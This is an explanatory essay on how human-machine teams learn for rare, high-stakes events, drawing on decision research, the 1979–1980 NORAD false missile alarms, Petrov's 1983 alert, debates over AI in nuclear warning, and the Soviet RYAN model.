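# Training human-machine teams for rare, high-stakes events

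## How teams learn, and what is missing when the event almost never happens

A human-machine team is a group of people and an automated or AI system that share one task, in which the people can accept, correct or reject the machine's output. The machine may be as simple as a rule that sounds an alarm when a radar reading crosses a threshold, or as complex as a language model that drafts options for a commander. Airport screeners, airline pilots, hospital staff and the military officers who watch for missile attacks all work in such teams.

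Most people in these teams do their real task every working day, but for some the task depends on an event that may never come. Early warning means detecting that an enemy is attacking, or preparing to attack, soon enough to act. Force planning means deciding years ahead what military forces to build and how to use them. A warning officer can serve a whole career without seeing an attack, and a planner who chooses ships for a war twenty years off will probably retire before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Soldiers have long faced this problem. According to the Marine Corps Association's *MCDP 7*, military forces "rarely get to practice their profession".

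A warning system can report an event that isn't happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a miss). Planners face loosely similar risks, since they can prepare for a war that never happens or neglect one that does.

### What a team has to learn

Training has to cover the task itself, such as what a missile launch looks like on the sensors or how quickly an opponent could move an army to a border. It also has to teach crew members about each other, so that everyone knows who holds which information and who has the authority to call off an alert. Finally, it has to teach them where the machine errs. A detector that is right 99 times in 100 overall may be wrong half the time in one kind of weather, and the crew needs to know which kind. This part of training is easy to neglect because a published accuracy figure seems to cover it.

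People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Experimenters have looked for both errors in officers and in the general public. Good training aims for calibrated reliance, which means trusting the machine as much as its accuracy in the situation warrants.

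Teams learn mostly from feedback. Outcome feedback tells people afterwards whether a judgment was right, as a chess player finds out at the end of every game. Process feedback tells them how well they made the judgment, whatever its result, as when a flying instructor tells a trainee that the landing was safe but the approach was too fast. A warning crew gets almost no outcome feedback about attacks, so how well it learns depends largely on how far process feedback can make up for that lack.

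### When experience produces skill

Experience does not always make people better at their work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to establish when it does. Klein had spent much of his career finding ways to use expert intuition, starting with fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

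They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that it offers cues with a stable relation to what happens next. And people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nursing in neonatal intensive care meets both conditions, because sick babies differ from healthy ones and a nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

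Long-range political forecasting is at the other extreme. Kahneman and Klein point to a fifteen-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that highly educated, experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In their view, no amount of practice would have helped, because the task is impossible. The two conditions are therefore linked. Experience can give accurate feedback only where the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler also stress in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

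People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have met the conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt convinced each time that he could predict how the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he kept feeling convinced even after seeing them. A missile warning crew is in a worse position than Kahneman was, because it gets no such statistics on its judgments of real attacks.

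Skill is also uneven across related tasks. An earlier review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein draw on, listed photo interpreters among the professions in which expertise develops and intelligence analysts among those in which experienced people perform poorly. Both may well work on the same warning. The interpreter might count forty more tanks in a depot than last week, while the analyst has to judge what the tanks are for. Kahneman worries that analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgments and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

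Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate, plentiful and linked to the judgments that led to each outcome, from wicked ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His standard example of a wicked environment is the practice of an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues before making the diagnosis and did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them typhoid and his diagnoses invariably proved right.

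Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the idea more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, which distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with test scores above ten never sees how the others would have performed. If good mentors then help everyone who gets hired, the test will look better than it is. The local university may also lower its standards, so that the applicants change without the manager noticing. Larger samples may not fix mismatches like these, because a thousand more hires with scores above ten would not show how people who scored eight would have performed.

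### Warning and force planning against the conditions

Early warning has some regularity. A missile in flight obeys physics, and Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker as a domain where the best moves reliably improve the odds but can still fail. Detecting preparations is harder, because an opponent who wants surprise will try to suppress or fake the cues. In both cases, the crew lacks the opportunity to learn. In Hogarth's terms, its learning setting consists of quiet shifts, exercises and false alarms, while its target setting contains an attack that nobody on the crew has observed. Attacks are missing from the crew's experience, as the missing applicants were from the manager's, but they are the entire reason the crew's job exists.

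Force planning also lacks regularity, though some parts of it are predictable. A shipyard can say roughly how long a destroyer takes to build. But the planner has to assume who the opponent will be in twenty years and what the quarrel will be about, and these are long-term political forecasts, the kind that Tetlock's experts did badly at. Military forces exist partly to deter, so the plan itself affects whether the war happens. After twenty years of peace, planners can't tell from the peace alone whether they got the plan right or nobody was ever going to attack.

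A machine can sometimes supply the experience that people lack. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms beat human judges where cues are weak, largely because algorithms apply those cues consistently, and they give loan approval as an example. Defaults are a small share of all loans, but a lender sees enough loans to collect a usable number of defaults. Missile attacks are a very different problem because there are few or no past cases to use.

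The two authors also list what anyone needs before building such an algorithm, including a body of similar cases, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. An attack-warning system has few or no real cases to train on. Adversaries also buy new missiles and change their tactics, so conditions in a real attack are likely to differ from the training data. For a force-planning model, even the criterion of success is disputed.

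This difficulty has a mathematical version. When independent outcomes are drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution, the "missing mass" is the total probability of all the outcomes that did not turn up in the sample. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can learn this quantity to within a given relative error for every possible distribution. Relative error matters here because an estimate of one in a thousand for an event whose true chance is one in a million is off by less than 0.001 in absolute terms, but by a factor of a thousand. To do better, the modeller has to add assumptions about the structure of the distribution. Physics and intelligence can justify some strong assumptions, so useful warning systems are still possible, but confidence in them comes from those assumptions, which more peacetime data can't replace.

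The people and the machine on a team tend to have the same gap in experience. If both have learned from the same exercises, the people are poorly placed to catch the machine's mistakes in a real attack because they have never watched it handle one. Kahneman and Klein want algorithms to stay under human supervision, but they also cite evidence that human operators grow more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

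### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a warning crew's system detects 99% of real attacks and also raises two false alarms a year. Real attacks come once in 1,000 years on average. This is the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs before taking any warning into account. Over 1,000 years, the system will produce an average of 0.99 true alarms and 2,000 false ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is 0.99 / 2,000.99, or about 1 in 2,000.

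| Change to the system | True alarms per 1,000 years | False alarms per 1,000 years | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 2,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Detection raised to 100% | 1 | 2,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 0.99 | 200 | about 1 in 200 |
| A second sensor must confirm | 0.98 | 2 | about 1 in 3 |

Better detection barely makes an alarm more credible. Cutting false alarms tenfold would be difficult to engineer and would still leave about 199 of every 200 alarms false. The last row assumes a second sensor that confirms 99% of real attacks and only one in a thousand of the first sensor's false alarms. This makes alarms much more credible, but only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Requiring both sensors to agree also roughly doubles the share of real attacks missed, from 1% to 2%.

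The base rate also changes. In a month of acute crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, again an invented figure. If false alarms still came at two a year, an alarm in that month would have about a 1 in 18 chance of being real. So a crew can't rely on one memorised figure for how far to trust the machine. It needs evidence that separates a real attack from a false alarm. In the basic case, that evidence would have to be about 2,000 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm to bring the odds to even.

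Under the basic assumptions, an officer who serves for twenty years will see about forty false alarms and has roughly a 2% chance of being in service when a real attack comes. An officer who decides that every alarm is false will almost certainly be right every time. The outcome feedback is quick and clear, and it trains the officer to ignore the one alarm that matters. Research on repeated choice suggests that ordinary learning has the same effect. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses models in which people pick whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. When fewer than about five past situations look similar, the rare bad outcome is often not among them, and people give it too little weight. Those models concern experiments with small losses over many trials, so applying them to missile crews is speculative, though plausible.

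### How long a proof would take

If we can't tell from real attacks whether a team is good, perhaps we can tell from simulations, which are artificial versions of a task or event made for practice or study. A team could in principle run through thousands of them, but how many would it need?

Say the team fails in a fraction p of cases. Its chance of getting through n independent exercises without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the testers need n to be so large that a team with failure rate p would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

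(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

By this calculation, a team would need to complete 2,995 exercises without a failure to support the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. At one exercise a week, that would take about 58 years. If the team failed once along the way, it would need roughly 4,750 exercises, or 91 years. A year of weekly exercises without a failure is more realistic, but it supports only the claim that the team fails in fewer than about 1 in 18 cases.

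Even 58 years is an underestimate, because the formula assumes that the exercises are independent, but a crew that rehearses one scenario 3,000 times mostly learns that scenario. The team would also change during the test as people retire and engineers update the software. Ten crews working in parallel could complete 3,000 exercises in about six years, but the result would measure only the average crew's performance. A computer could run 3,000 simulated attacks much faster without people taking part, but that would test only the machine.

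A perfect score in exercises is evidence only about events like those exercises. A simulation's validity is how far its results hold for the real event, and repeating the exercise cannot establish it. If the designers have pictured the wrong attack, even 3,000 successes do not show how the team would perform in the real one.

### Learning from one event, or from none

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn when disasters are rare. They can draw more from each event by examining more of its details and trying more than one interpretation. They can also simulate experience by working through events that nearly happened and histories that might have happened.

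Commercial flying has become so safe that an industry that learned only from accidents would seldom learn anything, as Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out. The note adopts March's advice to treat a single event as a detailed story instead of one data point, and it recommends learning from processes as well as outcomes. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on organisational learning, similarly distinguishes between treating rare events as probabilities to estimate from their frequency and treating them as occasions for people to make sense of something unusual. Only the second approach is useful after a single event, because one event is too few to calculate a meaningful frequency.

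The story of a single event can support many different lessons. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes how hard it can be to tell whether a condition that preceded an accident helped to cause it or was there by coincidence. Disputes over liability may then obscure the real causes. An organisation can produce as many simulated histories as it likes, but no real event constrains them, and they may only reproduce their writers' assumptions. Process feedback has a little of both problems, because the instructor who grades a crew's handling of a simulated attack has never seen a real one either.

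March and colleagues judged the methods by whether people in the organisation come to agree on what happened and whether what they agree on is correct. People can easily agree on an account that is wrong. March and colleagues acknowledged that neither remedy is guaranteed to produce agreement, valid knowledge or better performance, or even to ensure that the organisation survives.

Near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, seem to offer a solution because they really happened and are more common than disasters. Airline safety research described by Georgetown University includes one month of surveillance data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways that month, but at John F. Kennedy International, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 interactions, or about once in 18,600. One can track that rate and try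 to lower it, which isn't possible with a collision count of zero.

But people often take the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, even if they had not lowered their estimate of the probability of disaster. If that is why they took more risk, telling a crew the odds may not undo the effect of a near miss.

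Describing a near miss differently might change what people learn from it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next hazard and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held for household evacuation before hurricanes, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. None of these studies involved warning crews, but the American false missile alerts of 1979 and 1980 are similarly ambiguous, since they can be seen as proof that the safeguards worked or as evidence that disaster was close.

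An organisation also has to hear about its near misses before it can interpret them. American aviation collects reports of them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and pilots who report a possible violation get limited immunity from the FAA's penalties. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, study what could have happened as well as what did. Because reports come from the whole country, the analysts can see patterns that a single airline would dismiss as isolated events. Tamuz cautions that the number of reports does not measure safety, because it rises and falls with people's willingness to report.

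The system can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent wake of the Boeing 757, even when following at the prescribed distance. The reports did not reach the people at the FAA who could have changed the rules, and the agency took no corrective action until after several accidents.

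## Missile warning centres and their false alarms, 1979 to 1983

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American missile warning crews held four emergency conferences about possible attacks on North America, none of which happened. Senators and government auditors investigated afterwards, and historians have since obtained many of the secret memos, so one can follow what the crews saw and did almost minute by minute.

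### How the American system worked in 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a warning process that began with satellites. The satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Because other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can give a similar signal, the system also needed a second kind of sensor. Radars track the missile itself and do not depend on its heat, so something that caused a false signal in a satellite was unlikely to cause one in a radar.

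Coastal radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes of launch, and northern radars would pick up intercontinental missiles a few minutes later. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, but one launched from a submarine could arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts the crews relied on.

The data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the military command centre at the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the main coastal radar sent data directly to all four. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent on the results. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon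 could therefore compare two accounts of a submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD.

If anything looked suspicious, duty officers at the posts held a missile display conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could start moving bombers and command aircraft out of danger. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president.

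| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had called a missile attack conference in any earlier year either. By 1980 the crews were holding about twelve routine conferences a day, mostly about harmless signals or about sensors that engineers had moved or adjusted. They were also evaluating a possible threat every two or three days.

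Faulty equipment could also produce a false warning with no outside cause. NORAD staff told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. A new crew member therefore could not have looked up how the equipment had failed in the past.

### Four alarms with different causes

On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a military aide at the White House, at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes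 left.

Hart and Goldwater attributed this alarm to an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the event, Odom (1979) had reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling object was looking less likely as the cause, and that the software should have been able to distinguish one from a missile. The crew learned within minutes that the alarm was false, but the explanation took much longer and may be wrong.

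In the alarm of 15 March 1980, the sensors correctly detected four real missiles, which the Soviet Union had fired from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The crews had to work out where that missile was going.

The other two alarms came from NORAD's own computers.

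#### 9 November 1979

NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Earlier false warnings had looked different. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes this one as having the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed the same attack.

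NORAD was testing a new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives this account from declassified records. It corrects the newspaper story, still repeated, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

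Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*, which went to the White House with a covering memo by Odom (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor data did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference settled the matter in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Both figures are longer than the time Odom thought he had left in October.

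By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

#### 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In late May a faulty chip in the communications equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May, and that the crews recognised a fault and took no action.

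The next episode lasted about half an hour. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, whose officers said they could see nothing. NORAD's screen received its data by a different route, so it never showed the false numbers, and the crew could not see what NORAD's computers were sending to everyone else. Less than two minutes after the first warning, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

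SAC's screen cleared and then filled again, this time with 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the episode, the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, including 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the confusion and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it also set off the conference's normal procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that nothing was happening.

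Air Force staff told the senators that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because none of the sensors had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

To find the fault, NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration. On 6 June the fault returned, false missile warnings appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Engineers had installed software to catch the error, but it did not work. In effect, NORAD had tested on the live system, seven months after simulated data in the same computers caused the November alarm.

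*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June. The count of four is probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that the alarm did not reach the level of such a conference.

### What NORAD repaired

The most expensive fix was a separate test centre away from the mountain, so that engineers would no longer test software on the computers used to detect an attack. NORAD had asked for something similar before November 1979, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. According to GAO, the centre cost $16 million.

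The other repairs were simpler. NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and it added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. It also gave its crew a display of what the other posts were receiving, and the posts kept a voice line open so they could quickly identify a false display.

SAC also changed its rules. Until June its duty officer had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. According to the NORAD briefing paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would now wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or until data arrived directly from the sensors.

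These repairs addressed faults that had already appeared. GAO expected them to prevent a repeat of the November and June alarms but thought that errors like those of October and March could recur, because no one can build a system that covers every exception. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that false events had continued and that NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those of other commands.

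Officials disagreed about how worried to be. Brown found the November alarm reassuring on the whole, because people had overridden the computer's mistake. After the June alarms, he told Carter that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though not in the people. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not been close to nuclear war, while GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

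The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the outcome depended on calm conditions. If the alarms had come during a serious dispute with Moscow or a Soviet missile test, officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. He also thinks that blaming a 46-cent chip let the Pentagon avoid asking why a single chip could have such serious effects. His view is consistent with the experiments on near misses, in which people rated a manager who had been lucky about as highly as one who had succeeded.

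### What the crews could and could not learn

In eighteen months the crews examined 147 possible threats and found each time that there was no attack. Because no attack occurred, they could not learn whether they would miss one. Soviet tests and training launches showed whether the sensors could detect a real missile, but not whether a crew would recognise an attack and report it in time.

SAC's old rule sent bomber crews running to their aircraft during false alarms, but the new one might keep the bombers on the ground a few minutes longer in a real attack. The June alarms had made the disruption under the old rule obvious, while no event had shown the harm a delay could do. The new rule may still have been right. But an organisation that adjusts its rules after every false alarm and never has a miss to learn from will tend to become slower to believe a warning. Brown had a related worry,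 and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored".

The senators asked whether the controllers, who had dealt well with erroneous data, could also have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. The table applies the three signs that the crews relied on in June to the November alarm and to the senators' hypothetical case.

| Sign | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | A real attack during a fault like June's |
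|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sensors report missiles? | No | No | Yes |
| Do the numbers look like an attack? | Yes | No | Not reliably |
| Do all the posts see the same numbers? | Yes | No | Not reliably |

Two of the three signs would have been useless in November, because engineers had designed the simulated data to look like an attack and every post received it. The same two signs would mislead a crew in the senators' case, where the screens would be full of nonsense during a real attack. Only the direct sensor data would be reliable in all three situations. A crew that had learned from June might decide from the nonsense on the screen that the alarm was false, and be slow to check the sensors again.

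Checking the sensor data would not have been enough to expose the false alarm in October 1979, because a radar produced the false report. Crews therefore need practice with several kinds of failure, including some that have never happened.

Hart and Goldwater doubted that checklists could fill this gap. They thought a checklist essential in a real attack, because officers under enormous pressure would need procedures worked out calmly beforehand. But they asked whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and whether the controllers' training gave them the right balance between following the list and using their own judgment. They did not answer these questions, and their main recommendations concerned who should manage the warning system and how the Air Force should buy computers.

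One way to find out would be to put a simulated attack on the screens without telling the crew, much as airports add images of fake weapons to screeners' X-rays. The November alarm shows why that is dangerous in a missile warning centre, where people in several places may act on what they see before anyone can stop them. The Pentagon then banned connecting the test computer to the main system without first notifying everyone concerned. The ban was sensible, but it also means a drill on the live system can't surprise the crew.

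On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was in command of the Serpukhov-15 bunker when satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and radar had not confirmed the launches. Although he wasn't sure, he told his superiors that the alarm was false, which turned out to be correct.

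The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably goes too far, since his job was to report and others would have decided how to respond. He does not seem to have made the claim himself. His reasoning was also flawed, because he relied partly on the apparent attack being smaller than he had learned to expect. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real American attack that began with only a few missiles.

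### What machine learning would change

Missile warning has relied on computers for decades, but mostly on software that follows rules written by people, rather than machine learning, which finds patterns in data. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that early-warning systems use rules to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to human operators to check. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

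*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 specialists, says that the United States is probably exploring machine learning for its nuclear forces. But Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, saw no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two accounts probably differ because the workshop counted rule-based software as AI.

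#### More time to decide

Supporters of AI in missile warning mainly want to save time. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued for it in a public debate in early 2025, reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. An intercontinental missile arrives in half an hour at most, so the longer officers take to work out what is happening, the less time is left to decide what to do. If software can classify a launch and predict its path faster, she said, the military should use it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note a similar argument that earlier and more accurate warning could make a crisis more stable, because leaders would have time to think.

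The record of 1979 and 1980 partly supports this. The crews sorted through thousands of harmless detections, nearly all of which must have had an explanation that someone could check. A learning system would have had plenty of examples to train on and might have spared the crews much of that work. Better classification might also have prevented the October alarm, but it would not have prevented the November or June alarms, when the sensors were right but the display was wrong. Catching those errors required a check that the display matched the sensors, which NORAD's engineers could add with ordinary software.

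#### No attacks to train on

Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, took the other side in the debate. He pointed out that self-driving cars still have fatal accidents even though their makers have vast amounts of data from real roads. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear war for training or testing a system. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right about all 147 possible threats.

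Scharre worried most about a system that works well in peacetime and fails in a crisis. By then its operators would have years of evidence that it could be trusted, and they might have stopped checking it. Good feedback from quiet years would make this automation bias worse.

A learning system might also make mistakes that are harder to spot. The June 1980 errors were absurd, because 220 missiles had supposedly landed without doing any damage. A system that has learned what attacks should look like could make an error that looks like a real attack, as the November 1979 display did. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct. An officer who doubts the system may be unable to trace the mistake in the few minutes available.

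Shanahan is concerned that an error in one system could spread to others that depend on it, and that leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they see. Officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare NORAD's picture with data straight from the sensors, which suggests testing whether crews can still do the same with any new system. They can if a combined picture like Pathfinder's is added to the separate sources. They will lose that check if it replaces those sources, or if they get out of the habit of reading them.

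Faster analysis might not give leaders more time. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that quick answers from a machine would push people to decide quickly. They also noted that a government can gain time in other ways, such as changing its plans for responding to a warning, and that nobody had compared the risks.

#### Can AI cope with the unfamiliar?

Scharre also said that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty", while people can respond flexibly. As a general claim, this is out of date. By late 2026 AI models were solving research problems that had defeated human experts, which they could not have done by repeating training examples. The comparison also overstated people's advantage, since no living officer has experienced a nuclear attack either.

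His narrower point about warning still holds. Mathematicians or a computer program can check a model's proof line by line, and a mistake only wastes time. A warning crew has minutes to check a model's report of an attack and cannot wait to see whether it was right. Success in mathematics shows that newer models can handle unfamiliar problems, but not how often such a model would be wrong about an attack.

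#### Law and policy

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its examples, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, include the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These safeguards mostly protect the step from decision to launch. The examples do not include the accuracy of warnings, though a president could follow every rule and still act on a false warning.

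US Strategic Command, which now runs the American nuclear forces, went further in its 2025 statement to Congress, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. That seems to cover warning crews. However, the workshop participants knew of no official guidance for judging where AI belongs in the system, and they found no agreement on what human control means in practice.

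A person was in the loop during every alarm described here. Those people did well because they had independent data and knew how to read it, and a rule that only requires someone to be present guarantees neither. The Federation of American Scientists recommends special training in working critically with AI under stress. For a warning crew, that training would have to include sessions in which the machine is wrong but convincing, and others in which it gives several false alarms and then a true one.

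## Two warning programs, one with outcomes to learn from and one without

Radar crews look for missiles already in flight. Other warning programs try to detect an attack days earlier, while the enemy is still preparing. People collect signs of preparation, and a computer weighs them. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union's RYAN program watched for a nuclear attack that never came. From about 2019 to 2021, the US military's Raven Sentry forecast the frequent insurgent attacks in Afghanistan.

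### An index of national power

RYAN abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what outsiders know about its computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in the US. The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It never saw the data inside the Soviet model, so the report's figures are second-hand. The US government released the report in 2015 with parts still blacked out.

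By this account, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the balance of military, economic and political power. About 200 employees fed a database of 40,000 weighted elements, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The choice of elements reportedly reflected what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War.

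The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70. By 1984 the index stood at 45. If it fell below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to one passage, whose source is blacked out, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that anyone had tied the index to war plans, and could not tell how far it influenced the Politburo, the ruling committee, which received monthly reports from the model.

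The formula is not public, but a toy version shows how much the index depends on its weights. Suppose the Soviet Union has 40% of American industrial strength and 80% of American military strength. If the two count equally, the index is 60, which is safe. If industry counts for 90% and weapons for 10%, the index is 44, close to the critical threshold. The only difference is the modeller's opinion of how much each factor matters. Unlike a lender with its past loans, the KGB had no past nuclear attacks to check its weights against.

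Even a perfect index would have measured Soviet weakness rather than the danger of an attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The computer did not test that assumption, but a precise figure like 45 could easily make it seem tested. The Advisory Board suspected that Soviet leaders liked such numbers because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

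### Signs of preparation

RYAN also had people looking for signs of a coming attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. In February 1983 Moscow sent its officers in London and other NATO capitals a standing order to look for preparations. Moscow expected any strike to come seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision, and it wanted a report every two weeks, even if there was no news.

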